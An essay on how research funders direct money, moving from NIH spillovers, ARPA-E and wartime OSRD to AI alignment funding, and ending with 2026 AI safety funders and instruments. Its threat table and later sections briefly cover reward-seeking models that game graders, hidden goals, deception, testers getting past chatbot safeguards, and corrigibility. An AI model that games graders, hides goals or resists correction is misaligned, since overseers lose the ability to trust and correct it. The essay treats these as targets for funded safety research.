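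The team defined "a different disease" by funding institute, assigning each patent to the institute that had paid for the largest share of the NIH-funded papers it cited. A patent on a leukaemia drug could therefore count as a benefit to another disease if its inventors had relied mainly on papers funded by an institute for general medical science. The result measures how often findings cross from one budget to another, which is slightly different from how often they cross from one illness to another. Movement between budgets is what matters to a funder deciding how to credit grants.

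*The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) followed a larger set of 365,380 grants from 1980 to 2007. Patents directly acknowledged 8.4% of the grants, usually because a university had patented its own discovery. But 31% of the grants led to papers cited in private companies' patents, so counting only direct acknowledgments would miss most of the connections.

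They also found that 35% of grants whose summaries named a disease led to work cited in a patent, compared with 30% of other grants. Research involving patients did no better than other research, and work that NIH asked for did about as well as work that scientists proposed themselves. Only 5% of all grants led to a paper cited in a patent on a marketed drug, and grants that named no disease did about as well as the others by that stricter measure too.

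This comparison is weaker than the one based on windfalls. It describes the grants NIH chose to fund and doesn't show what would happen if NIH moved money from one kind to the other. Some applicants may mention a disease mainly because a disease institute is paying. A citation can be a legal formality, since inventors have to list earlier work whether or not it helped them. Grants without a stated disease did nearly as well as the others but no better, so the result partly supports each side in the dispute over basic research in interpretability.

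### The price of moving scientists to a new topic

If a disease gets too little attention, NIH can set money aside and request applications on it. In *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), NIH staff say they use these requests to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where NIH has no active grants. A former director of NIH's mental health institute said NIH also uses them because ordinary reviewers may mark down risky ideas.

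Myers studied which scientists respond to which requests, using more than 20 million scientist-request pairs. On average, a scientist had about a one in 1,800 chance of applying to a given request. The request's similarity to the scientist's earlier papers, as measured by an algorithm, affected that chance far more than the money on offer. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

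Persuading a scientist to move one standard deviation further from past work took about a fourfold increase in expected funding. The abstract of Myers's working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as $1 million a year. Expected funding depends on both the chance of winning a grant and its size, so NIH could raise it by accepting more applicants or by offering larger grants.

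One standard deviation is a small move. Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. For that team, the move is roughly the difference between working next on a dengue vaccine in monkeys and working next on a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. The team would still use most of its skills, but on a different virus.

This suggests that alignment researchers may not switch threats easily, even if they can keep their tools. Switching is hard in medicine partly because of laboratories, where one piece of equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas an interpretability researcher can usually apply existing software to a new problem. But scientists also stay put because of what they know and enjoy, and alignment researchers have the same reasons. The fourfold figure can't be applied directly to alignment, but it does suggest that a funder should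 test how many people a funding call attracts before planning a large programme around it.

Targeted funding may still be worth its high price. The scientists who responded to NIH's requests seem to have been more productive, and Myers concludes that this may more than make up for the extra cost. The earlier working paper more cautiously judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal. In Myers's most heavily controlled comparison, winning either kind of grant led to an increase of about 7% in the average impact score of the journals where a scientist published.

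The cheapest way to fill a gap is probably to start with researchers whose work is already closest to it. A funder worried about hidden goals could first approach people who build probes for misuse, then people who test models for deception, and only then theorists who would have to learn experimental work. A broad call for proposals also reaches more researchers who would need to change little about their work. When Congress asked for work on Zika in 2016, NIH included the virus in a wider request on dangerous pathogens, so researchers already working on similar viruses could apply.

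### Whether spillovers reach neglected diseases

Public-health researchers often measure the burden of a disease in disability-adjusted life years. These add the years that people lose by dying early to the years they live with illness, weighted by how severe it is. A funder can compare this burden with research effort:

relative effort = disease's share of research money ÷ disease's share of the burden

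A result of 1 means that a disease's share of funding matches its share of the burden, and 0.2 means that it gets a fifth of the funding it would receive based on burden alone.

Research does respond to need to some extent. Myers cites a 2011 study by Bhattacharya and Packalen, who found that biomedical scientists as a group tend to study diseases that affect more people. In 2015, Hegde and Sampat found that lobbying by disease advocacy groups influences which diseases Congress asks NIH to study, and that there was more lobbying for diseases with a heavier burden and better scientific prospects. Large gaps can still remain, especially for people too ill or too few to organise a campaign.

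Matching funding exactly to disease burden would also be a mistake, because some diseases are harder to make progress on. Within about 15 years of being awarded, more than 60% of grants from NIH's allergy and infectious diseases institute had led to work cited in a patent, compared with 20% of grants from its mental health institute. Azoulay and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the institutes, because they fund different kinds of research and face problems of different difficulty. A low ratio, like an empty cell, is a reason to look for the cause.

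Spillovers may make such gaps less worrying, depending on which diseases benefit. If half the value of research goes to other diseases, a neglected one could benefit without any money of its own. Suppose diseases A, B and C share $100 million, and half the value of research on each spills over. In the first case, that half is split evenly between the other two diseases. In the second, B and C have similar biology, so each benefits only from research on the other and from a little of the research on A. All the numbers except the half are invented.

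| Disease | Share of burden | Money received | Value of research, even spillovers | Value of research, spillovers mainly between B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $10 million | $27.5 million | $5 million |
| B | 30% | $60 million | $40 million | $47.5 million |
| C | 20% | $30 million | $32.5 million | $47.5 million |

The relative effort for A is 0.2 if only money is counted. When spillovers are spread evenly, it rises to 0.55, just over half of what A's burden would suggest. In the second case it falls to 0.1, because some of the value of A's funding goes elsewhere and none comes back. Total spillover is the same in both cases, and Azoulay and colleagues estimated only the total.

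The second case is a real possibility in alignment. Work on deception may well help against reward-seeking, since both require tools that reveal a model's goals. But it may do nothing about harm from many AI systems with different owners, which could occur even if every model were honest. If a funder learns that half the value of its grants comes from progress on threats they weren't meant to address, it should credit the grants with that value, record which threats it applies to, and keep directly funding work on any threat that receives none.

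### Where the comparison fails

Patents are a poor measure of health. Many never lead to a product, and a trial showing that a common operation is useless could help thousands of patients without producing a patent. The extra $10 million that produced 2.7 patents produced only 0.08 patents on drugs in late-stage trials or on the market, about one per $125 million. By one rough calculation, each dollar of NIH money led to $2.34 in drug sales, but Azoulay and colleagues decline to state a rate of return because doing so would suggest more confidence than they have.

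Drug companies also search published research for findings they can turn into products, and 39% of their life-science patents cite NIH-funded work. A discovery made with cancer money can therefore reach patients with another disease without NIH planning it. Companies likewise look for findings they can use in alignment training, but few would pay to reduce the risks from competition between AI developers. Where there is no buyer, a funder may have to pay someone to adapt a finding from one threat to another.

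Spillovers can also be slow. Of the grants NIH awarded between 1980 and 1985, only 20% had led to work relevant to a patent ten years later. For those from 1991 to 1995, the share was heading towards 40%. If the shortest forecasts of AI progress are right, spillovers this slow would come too late to matter. Alignment researchers can share code within days and don't have to wait for clinical trials, so their findings should spread faster. But their findings may also become outdated sooner, because what is true of one model may not hold for its successor, whereas a finding about how cells divide will still hold in 20 years.

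Alignment funders can't measure their own spillovers this way either. Even with 153,076 grants, the windfall method gave a range that started at about zero, and no alignment funder will have close to that many. Funders could instead work backwards from a few dozen safeguards that AI companies use today, asking the engineers which research they drew on and looking up which threat that research was originally meant to address. The sample would be small, the engineers' memories would be imperfect, and the answers would leave out research that nobody has used yet. But the results would give a first idea of how often alignment research helps with a threat it wasn't funded for.

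## When directed research missions work

NIH mostly waits for scientists to propose projects and then chooses among them. In a mission-oriented programme, the funder starts with a practical goal and gives someone the authority to direct research towards it. The best-known examples produced the atomic bomb, the Moon landing and the early internet. People remember these programmes because they succeeded, so they are poor evidence of how often missions work.

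### How the ARPA model works

The US Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. By 2018 it had about 100 programme managers and spent about $3 billion a year. Other departments copied it, including the Department of Energy, whose version, ARPA-E, received its first funding in 2009. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes what the two agencies have in common.

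Both have unusually flexible administration. Each reports directly to the top of its department, can hire outside the normal civil service rules, and can tailor contracts to particular projects. Programme managers come from universities, companies and other parts of government, and usually stay for three to five years.

Each manager designs a programme. At ARPA-E, a manager can spend 18 months talking to researchers and companies, looking for a promising technology that other funders have neglected. A programme might have $30 million for ten teams, and often has a technical target. In 2010, ARPA-E ran a programme on storing electricity for the grid and accepted only ideas with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, low enough to transform the industry.

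Managers also choose the projects. ARPA-E asks outside experts to review proposals, but its managers don't have to follow the scores. If it had ranked proposals only by average score, it would not have funded about half the projects it chose between 2009 and 2015. Azoulay and colleagues think this freedom helps unusual ideas, because reviewers tend to give novel proposals lower scores.

After making an award, the manager reviews progress every quarter and can change the budget, revise the milestones or stop the project. This makes it cheaper to try a doubtful idea. Suppose ten projects would each cost $1 million a year for three years. If the manager stops the six weakest after one year, the programme has spent or committed $18 million instead of $30 million, leaving $12 million to expand the other four or try something else.

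Azoulay and colleagues suspect that these practices depend on one another, so a funder who copied only one might gain little, but nobody has tested this. The model also depends heavily on the talent of its managers, who often leave before anyone knows whether their programmes worked.

Giving researchers more freedom can work well too. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute lets the scientists it funds choose and change their own direction. These scientists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose NIH grants had set aims. Publishing high-impact papers is a different goal from making batteries cheaper, though, and a funder who wants a particular result may have good reason to keep more control.

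### Where the model fits

Azoulay and colleagues use three criteria to judge whether a research area suits an ARPA. One is a practical mission with measurable goals. They doubt that NIH's BRAIN Initiative would qualify, because nobody can practically measure how well scientists understand the human brain. The same objection applies to a mission to "understand neural networks". A mission's measure of progress also has to track its practical goal, as the cost of a battery does, because having a number to improve isn't enough, as Google DeepMind found with sparse autoencoders.

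The technology should also be at an early stage, which they call a "nascent S-curve". A technology's performance plotted against the effort put into it often forms an S-shape, because progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the technology approaches its limits. An ARPA looks for technologies near the start of the curve, where the basic idea exists but few people have worked on it and there is plenty of room for improvement. This rules out science without a use in mind, which is too early, and small improvements to an established product, which are too late.

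Finally, there should be an "inefficient innovation system", in which something stops good ideas from reaching users through the market. New energy technologies often need a lot of money for demonstration plants and have to compete immediately with established suppliers. The path is much clearer in medicine, where a small company can take a drug through early trials and then sell itself to a larger one. Alignment resembles both cases, since AI companies readily pay for training on feedback but may have little reason to pay for a method with a high safety tax.

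### What happened to the companies ARPA-E funded

ARPA-E projects were five times as likely to produce both a patent and a scientific publication as projects from the Energy Department's other research programmes, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2018). The comparison is partly unfair, since most of the other programmes concentrate on either basic or applied research and we would expect fewer of their projects to produce both.

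*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) makes a more careful comparison, between 25 young companies that ARPA-E funded in 2010 and 1,262 other clean-technology startups of similar age. Some of the other startups had narrowly missed out on ARPA-E funding, and some had grants from a different Energy Department office. The researchers controlled for each company's age, type of technology, earlier patents and earlier investment. They also repeated the analysis on 238 closely matched companies, including 23 of the 25 that ARPA-E funded.

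The statistical model gives a coefficient, which converts into a ratio of patenting rates:

ratio of patenting rates = e^coefficient

In the matched comparison, ARPA-E companies filed successful patent applications at about 2.2 times the rate of similar companies (95% range 1.5 to 3.2), based on a coefficient of 0.79. The rejected applicants and the companies with grants from the other office had no clear advantage. So neither public money alone nor the kind of company that applies to ARPA-E seems to explain the difference.

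The business results were less encouraging. Goldstein and colleagues found no significant difference between ARPA-E's companies and similar startups in survival to 2019, the chance of being bought or listed on a stock exchange, or venture capital raised. ARPA-E's companies raised an estimated 1.9 times as much venture capital, but the uncertainty range was 0.7 to 5.1. With only 25 companies, the study could easily have missed a real advantage. ARPA-E's companies did better than the rejected applicants, who raised only about a tenth as much venture capital as other clean-technology startups.

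ARPA-E's money and advice may have led companies to produce the extra patents, or its managers may have been good at spotting companies that were already going to invent more. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Before the awards, 56% of the winners had venture capital, compared with 18% of the rejected applicants. The study adjusted for that difference but couldn't adjust for everything a manager might notice in a proposal. Managers may also have encouraged companies to patent, since the agency likes to publicise patents. Assigning awards by lottery among equally good applicants would have largely separated the effect of the awards from the effect of the managers' choices.

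### American research in the Second World War

In June 1940, the engineer Vannevar Bush and several other leading scientists persuaded President Roosevelt to put scientists to work on military problems before the United States entered the war. Their committee grew into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which spent more than $536 million (over $9 billion in 2022 dollars) on more than 2,500 contracts. It supported work on radar, the mass production of penicillin, and the research on atomic fission that became the Manhattan Project.

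Gross and Sampat (2022) argue in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) as a whole is sometimes a better comparison for a new research mission than the Manhattan Project, which advocates of such missions usually invoke. OSRD ran dozens of programmes at once for several branches of the military and moved scarce scientists towards the most urgent ones. Alignment also involves many threats and many possible methods, so a single project with a single design would probably suit it badly.

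OSRD's scientists set priorities with military officers who knew the problems in the field. Contracts stated the objective but left the method to the researchers, who typically had about six months to show enough progress for a renewal. OSRD could review a proposal within a week, and work often started before anyone had signed the contract.

The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) concentrated some research in one place and spread other research out, depending on the problem. The parts of a radar system have to work together, so OSRD put most radar research in one laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The laboratory employed over 4,000 people at its peak. Researchers can test malaria drugs separately, so the malaria programme involved many universities and companies. An alignment funder could make the same distinction. Many teams can search independently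 for ways around a model's safeguards, but building a new kind of AI system probably needs one large team.

The malaria programme tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. One product was chloroquine, which became a major treatment but arrived too late for the war. Soldiers instead took atabrine, which was on sale before the war but had unpleasant side effects. After researchers showed in 1943 that it was safe and effective, General MacArthur more or less ordered his troops to take it, and by 1944 malaria had fallen sharply. Most of the immediate benefit therefore came from properly testing an existing drug and from a commander with the authority to make his troops take it.

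In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) used data on all OSRD-funded inventions and found that the programme set off technology clusters across the country, with more high-tech businesses and jobs. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s. This is good evidence that a large public investment in applied research can change an economy, but it doesn't show whether OSRD's way of directing the research worked better than another way of spending the same money.

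Other research missions may not get the same results. Much of what historians know about OSRD's methods comes from the people who ran it, some of whom wanted to influence later policy. The war gave almost everyone the same goal, and OSRD relied on basic science that already existed. James Conant, one of its leaders, thought basic research should be done before a crisis. Bush warned against using wartime methods in peacetime.

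### When knowledge or agreement is missing

In December 1971, President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act and began what became known as the War on Cancer. Its supporters, like those of the Apollo programme, took inspiration from the Manhattan Project. They hoped for a cure within a few years, but the US death rate from cancer kept rising for about two decades. It has fallen since, partly because fewer people smoke.

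One problem was that researchers in 1971 knew too little about cancer to draw up a sensible engineering plan for a cure. It was only in 1976 that they showed that normal cells carry genes that can turn cancerous. "Cancer" is also many diseases, with different causes and treatments. The cancer institute has still paid for a lot of useful biology, including work in the field that led to Gleevec. But a funder who had promised a cure by a fixed date would have had to count the programme as a failure.

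In his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, Nelson, the economist behind the fighter-aircraft example, asked more generally why a country that put people on the Moon could not give many of its own citizens safety, good health and a decent education. Part of the answer, as summarised in *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?* in Issues in Science and Technology, is that nobody had strong practical knowledge of how to solve such complex problems. People also disagree about the goal. Parents, teachers and politicians want different things from a school, whereas everyone could tell whether astronauts had landed on the Moon.

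Nelson's later paper *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (2002) looked at why some fields advance so much faster than others. The fast ones all seemed to have a strong applied science, which helped inventors see which ideas were promising. It also gave them quick, cheap ways to test a design before building it at full size, as aircraft designers did with wind tunnels. Nelson thought teaching had improved little in a century, and *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011) again contrasted medicine with education.

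Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz turned the argument into three rules for when technology can fix a social problem, which Hill sets out in *Three rules for technological fixes*. First, the technology should contain most of the cause-and-effect link between the problem and its solution. Second, people should be able to judge the results by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Third, research should improve a standard technical core that already exists. Vaccines meet all three rules. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* explains that no method of teaching reading is comparably reliable, because the best approach depends on the child, the teacher and the school.

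By the first rule, a proof that a program can't crash in a certain way is more like a vaccine, because it holds wherever people run that program under the stated conditions. Training a model to behave well is more like teaching, because the result depends on the model, the data and the situations in which it is later used.

### The European case for missions and its critics

The economist Mariana Mazzucato has done much to revive interest in missions. In a 2018 report for the European Commission, she recommended missions that are bold and matter to the public, have measurable targets and deadlines, and are ambitious but realistic. They should also bring together different disciplines and industries, and leave room for several competing solutions. In her view, governments should not only correct market failures but also choose a direction and accept risks that private investors won't.

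The European Union adopted five missions in 2021, covering cancer, adaptation to climate change, cities, oceans and soil. The cities mission aims for 100 climate-neutral cities by 2030. Because the targets fall mainly in 2030, evaluators can so far judge how officials have organised the missions but not whether the approach achieves its goals. Even in 2030, it will be hard to know how many of the cities would have cut their emissions anyway.

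*Back Down to Earth*, a reply in Boston Review to Mazzucato and two co-authors, points out that earlier moonshots were unusual. The government was the only customer, the technology had to work only a few times, cost hardly mattered, and success did not require deep changes in politics or society. Alignment is harder in nearly all these respects. A safeguard has to work across millions of conversations, on models from competing companies that care a great deal about cost.

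Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula go further in *Learning from Overrated Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies*. Their cases include the War on Cancer, and they conclude that missions can't solve "wicked" problems, which have no agreed definition or test of success. They also warn that politicians and officials have their own interests, that companies will lobby for a share of the money, and that supporters of missions tend to ignore what else the money could have funded. An alignment mission would face these risks too, since the companies best able to do the work would also benefit from the contracts.

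These objections are strongest against broad missions. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, suggests thinking of missions as a hierarchy from the very broad to the specific. "Make AI safe" would be at the top, and "halve the rate at which testers get past this safeguard" near the bottom. A funder can reject the first as a research mission and still run the second.

### Why failures have to be informative

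The evidence for directed research is weak. In *ARPA*, Fuchs calls large-scale causal evaluation "elusive". ARPA-style agencies try to produce rare breakthroughs, one of which can justify many failures. Politicians have to set the agencies' budgets long before anyone could count the breakthroughs.

A short track record is weak evidence of how good an agency is. Suppose one agency's programmes succeed 10% of the time and another's succeed 20% of the time. If each runs ten programmes, there is about a 38% chance that the better agency will have no more successes than the worse one. In practice, success rates are hardly known. Adam Russell, in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* (Issues in Science and Technology), gives an unofficial consensus that 5–30% of an ARPA's programmes should succeed.

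Russell worked at two ARPAs for 11 years before becoming the first, temporary leader of the ARPA for health, and was surprised by how little anyone knew about what makes them work. The advice is often contradictory. For instance, an ARPA is told to stop many ideas early but also to avoid giving up on a good idea too soon. Russell proposes making failures "intelligible" by collecting managers' predictions before a programme starts, examining afterwards what went right and wrong, and using the results to test beliefs about how an ARPA should work.

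An alignment funder could do this with little effort. Before funding ten projects, the manager writes down a chance of success for each. If the average is 20%, about two should succeed. If eight do, the manager has probably been choosing safe projects or setting easy targets. Having none succeed isn't very surprising, since it would happen about 11% of the time, but none out of thirty would be a reason to worry. The project form in an earlier section already includes a question about what result would show that a method doesn't work, so the funder would have most of the information needed for a useful post-mortem.

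Funders can also experiment with how they run their own programs. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the existing agencies vary how long projects last, how often reviews happen and how long managers serve, then compare the results.

### Testing AI threats against five conditions

These cases suggest five conditions for a successful research mission: people agree on the goal, someone can measure the result, enough basic knowledge exists to begin, a known user wants the output, and the person in charge can stop projects that aren't working. The evidence is a handful of histories and one small statistical comparison, so these conditions are better for spotting likely failures than for predicting success.

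The table shows how the conditions apply to six threats, based on the evidence from earlier sections. The last column gives a result that should lead the manager to stop a project, because a manager with the power to stop a project also needs to know when to use it.

| Threat | Agreed goal | Measurable result | Basic knowledge | User | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a company's chatbot | Largely | How often skilled testers obtain dangerous help | Good; companies already run monitors | The company's safety team | Testers get through as often as before |
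| Break-ins through software flaws | Yes | A computer can check each proof | Good, if someone can define the property | People who maintain the software | The proofs miss the flaws attackers use |
| Reward-seeking | Yes | Partly; null results are hard to interpret | Partial | Teams that train models | The measure fails on models trained to please a grader |
| Hidden goals | Yes | Only in models that researchers gave hidden goals | Weak | Auditors | The tool adds nothing to simpler methods |
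| Harm from interacting AI systems | Disputed | No agreed measure | Weak | Unclear | Hard to state yet |
| Competition between AI developers | Disputed | Possible, such as whether companies keep a commitment | Mostly political | Governments | No technical result would settle it |

Software security is the best candidate for a directed research mission. The core technology already works, AI has made the proofs much cheaper, and many organisations would like safer software. A mission could name the 500 most widely used open-source libraries and the properties to prove for each. It would still need to help maintainers adopt the verified versions, which might otherwise go unused, like the ARPA-E patents that found no customers.

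Misuse of chatbots is also suitable for a directed mission, although a company's monitors don't cover models that anyone can download and run. Those models would need a separate programme with a different user, and its success would be much less certain.

A mission to eliminate reward-seeking would be premature. A narrower mission could aim to develop a measurement of reward-seeking that works on models from at least three developers and correctly identifies models that researchers have trained to please a grader. Later programmes could use it to test whether their methods are improving, as aircraft designers used wind tunnels to test their designs. Hidden goals need more exploratory work first, because success on artificial cases may not carry over to real ones. A funder could support several approaches with small grants and start a mission if one of them begins to work on models that nobody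 has deliberately given hidden goals.

The last two threats look more like the ghetto in Nelson's comparison than the Moon landing. Companies, governments and the public may disagree about how AI systems with different owners should share resources or settle conflicts, and better algorithms won't resolve that. Research can still help with parts of the problem. For example, two governments that had agreed to limit training runs would each need a way to check that the other was complying. Research on this would have clear users and a measurable result, but only once the governments had agreed on something to check.

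A directed mission can also be too slow. An ARPA-E manager may need 18 months to design a programme, and the projects then last about three years, so results could take four and a half years. That is far too slow if AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects. OSRD is the better model under such a forecast because it reviewed proposals in a week and renewed contracts every six months. A short timeline is also another reason to begin with methods that already work. Someone who expects AI to reach that level in 2040 or later has time for the slower process and more basic research.

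### Paying for methods with a high safety tax

Dung and Mai suggested public funding for Scientist AI and iterated amplification, which companies probably won't pay for on their own. Scientist AI fits two of the requirements for an ARPA well, since the idea is at an early stage and the market is unlikely to develop it. The difficulty is getting someone to use it once it has been developed.

A safety tax consists of the one-time cost of developing a method and the ongoing cost of using it. Suppose a method takes $300 million to develop and makes AI 30% more expensive to run. A company that spends $10 billion a year on running its models would pay an extra $3 billion every year. A public programme that covered the $300 million would pay only about 3% of the total cost over the first three years, so the company would still have good reason to refuse to use the method.

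ARPA-E had a milder version of this problem, since its companies invented more but had no clear advantage in the market. Physics Today's *ARPA-E can't reach the promised land alone* reports that such inventions need further public programmes and market incentives to reach users. DARPA and OSRD had an easier task because the armed forces were waiting for much of what they produced.

A public mission would therefore do better to target the tax itself. A Scientist AI programme could set a goal like the $100 battery, which would be to match an ordinary model on an agreed set of scientific questions while using no more than 10% extra computing power. Meeting that goal would reduce the yearly cost in the example from $3 billion to $1 billion. For iterated amplification, the target could be the number of hours people spend splitting up each task. A first programme of ARPA-E's size, with perhaps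 $30 million for ten teams, couldn't build a competitor to the leading models, but it could show whether the gap narrows as the designs improve. The manager should stop the programme if the gap hasn't narrowed after two years.

The programme would need to test safety separately, because a Scientist AI that matched ordinary models by acquiring goals undetected would defeat the programme's purpose. The safety test is harder to design than the cost test, and it is limited by the same weak knowledge noted in the row for hidden goals.

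Governments could also become the first customers, buying a slower, safer system for work where mistakes are very damaging, such as running a power grid or checking what other AI systems propose to do. This would give developers some income and show how the system performs in real use. But government purchases would probably be only a small part of the market. If the tax stayed high, most companies would adopt the method only if the law required them and their competitors to.

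## How AI safety funders divide and deliver their money

Funders outside the AI companies expect to give roughly $1.9 billion to AI safety in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. More than half would come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. These totals are sums of the estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as updated on 1 November. Manifund runs a website where donors fund publicly posted projects, and is itself one of the smaller funders in the table.

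| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Its budget for all catastrophic risks, including some unrelated to AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A guess; in June it was finalising more than $130 million in grants |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60 million | $200 million | A target on a hiring page it has since removed |
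| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million | The most it plans to give to all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | A target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million | Its main 2026 round |
| Lightcone Commons, a platform for many donors | None | $45 million | Its own estimate for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million | Private communication |
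| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | A guess, since it hasn't published totals |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million | Mostly projections |

The figures are rough and change often. An estimate for Longview earlier in 2026 was $350 million, calculated by doubling its giving in the first half of the year. SFF expected to recommend $14–28 million in its main round but recommended $63 million. Some money also appears twice in the figures because Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, one of the four smaller funders.

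Coefficient's public database is incomplete. It lists $324 million for 2025 from Coefficient's AI fund and $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. But Manifund points out that Coefficient has said it committed $351 million that year to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding alone. The database also omits two of Coefficient's largest recent grants, $160 million to a new research organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research.

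Manifund doesn't divide these totals by method or threat, but it runs a database called Trace, which covers more than 4,900 grants worth $3.5 billion from over 800 funders. Someone could label those grants using a method-threat table and add up the dollars in each cell. The result would have large gaps, since Trace itemises only 9% of its estimated total for the Tactical Opportunities Fund's giving.

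### How programmes draw their lines

In 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research in 21 directions, including adversarial testing, model transparency and theory. Its *Request for Proposals* justified the call by the risk of misaligned AI, but the research areas it listed were closer to methods than to threats. Staff running a call like this can easily see which areas attract few good proposals. They are less likely to notice that no proposal addresses a particular step in a threat, unless applicants have to name the step. Open Philanthropy was the largest funder and had the money to act on any gap it found.

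The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, mostly organises its AI resilience programme by threat. The programme covers biological threats, cyberattacks, AI's effects on young people, and the safety of AI models, an area so broad that it could include most alignment research. Its staff can notice when a threat has no projects, but Manifund could find only three publicly named people working on the programme. The foundation also takes no applications for safety work, so a researcher with a suitable method can't simply propose using it. By 1 November, it hadn't published a list of the grants it was finalising in June, which makes it hard for other funders to avoid duplicating them.

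Schmidt Sciences specified both a method and a threat in one of its 2026 calls. According to Ohio State University's *Event Recap*, the call offered $300,000 to $1 million for interpretability methods that detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models. Proposals that share a method and a threat are fairly easy to compare, and both the funder and the applicants know what the work is for. But someone with a better way to catch deception that doesn't involve interpretability can't apply. The call closed in May and decisions were due in the summer, but Schmidt had announced no awards by November.

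#### A fund with many backers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Further backers, including OpenAI and Microsoft, brought the total to £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round, which drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 proposals and helped those applicants improve their plans, budgets and theories of change. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 received grants.

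The project drew in people from outside alignment research. One of its grants supports economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere who are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI systems. Another supports physicists working on a training algorithm whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce. The project also funds LawZero's work on Scientist AI, one of the methods that Dung and Mai recommended for public funding.

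The institute is well placed to see which subjects researchers want to work on, and it can respond in the next call. Its backers can support more research without hiring people to assess it. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, pays for additional projects that had already been vetted. It also argues for "uncorrelated" outside research in case today's main methods don't scale as expected, which is the same reason a portfolio needs methods that don't all fail under the same condition.

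#### Backing organisations

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving also launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start organisations that take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Coefficient publishes a list of initiatives it would like to fund, so it identifies many of the gaps and lets founders decide how to fill them. Funding comes in stages, from $200,000–$2 million for a new idea to $20 million–$200 million or more for an organisation ready to grow.

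Resolution shows how large such grants can be. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the UK institute's chief scientist, and other researchers started it in June 2026 to pursue alignment methods that give more confidence than today's. Many of its bets involve theory, which the founders expect to make automated research more productive by helping filter out bad ideas. Resolution says it aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. The learning-theoretic agenda, by comparison, had three full-time researchers.

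Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. Neither condition requires a particular research result. Resolution says that finding evidence of why alignment is hard would be a useful outcome, so Coefficient could learn something even if the methods fail. It could learn more by agreeing in advance on a result that would lead Resolution to drop one of its bets.

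This grant is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Resolution's leaders will now make many of the decisions about methods that a funder would otherwise make project by project. They also have a small budget for outside alignment research, which they can use to fill some of the gaps they find.

### Choosing an instrument for a gap

An empty cell in a method-threat table can have several causes, and different funding instruments suit different ones.

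| What the funder knows | Instrument | Current example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful ideas may exist in other fields, but the funder doesn't know where | Open call | The Alignment Project | Popular subjects attract the most proposals |
| A threat is neglected, and people nearby have suitable skills | Call for a named gap | The Corrigibility Research Fund | Few people may respond if the topic is far from their current work |
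| The goal is measurable, and several pieces of work have to fit together | Directed programme | AI Forge, from two US government agencies, is the nearest | Needs a skilled manager with the power to stop projects |
| Success is easy to recognise, but nobody knows who can achieve it | Prize | SFF's inspection prize | Entrants bear the cost of failure |
| The work needs a large or permanent team | New organisation | Resolution | Hard to close once people depend on it |

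#### Calls for a named gap

The Corrigibility Research Fund pays for research on AI systems that accept correction and shutdown, a problem that seemed neglected based on the agenda and staff counts. Manifund reports that the fund's first round gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. The fund had also paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work by the end of September. The total of $207,000 is about an eighth of Coefficient's average grant in 2025.

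The fund drew more than 100 applicants for such a small sum, which suggests that a shortage of money limits this work more than a shortage of interested people. However, nobody has published how many of the rejected proposals were good. A larger funder could easily find out by asking the fund's manager which ones deserved support.

To fill some gaps, funders need to aim funding calls at people who don't do technical research. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, run with Macroscopic, offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI development safer. These countries could, for example, independently evaluate AI systems and verify international agreements. This work is relevant to competition between AI developers.

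#### Directed programmes

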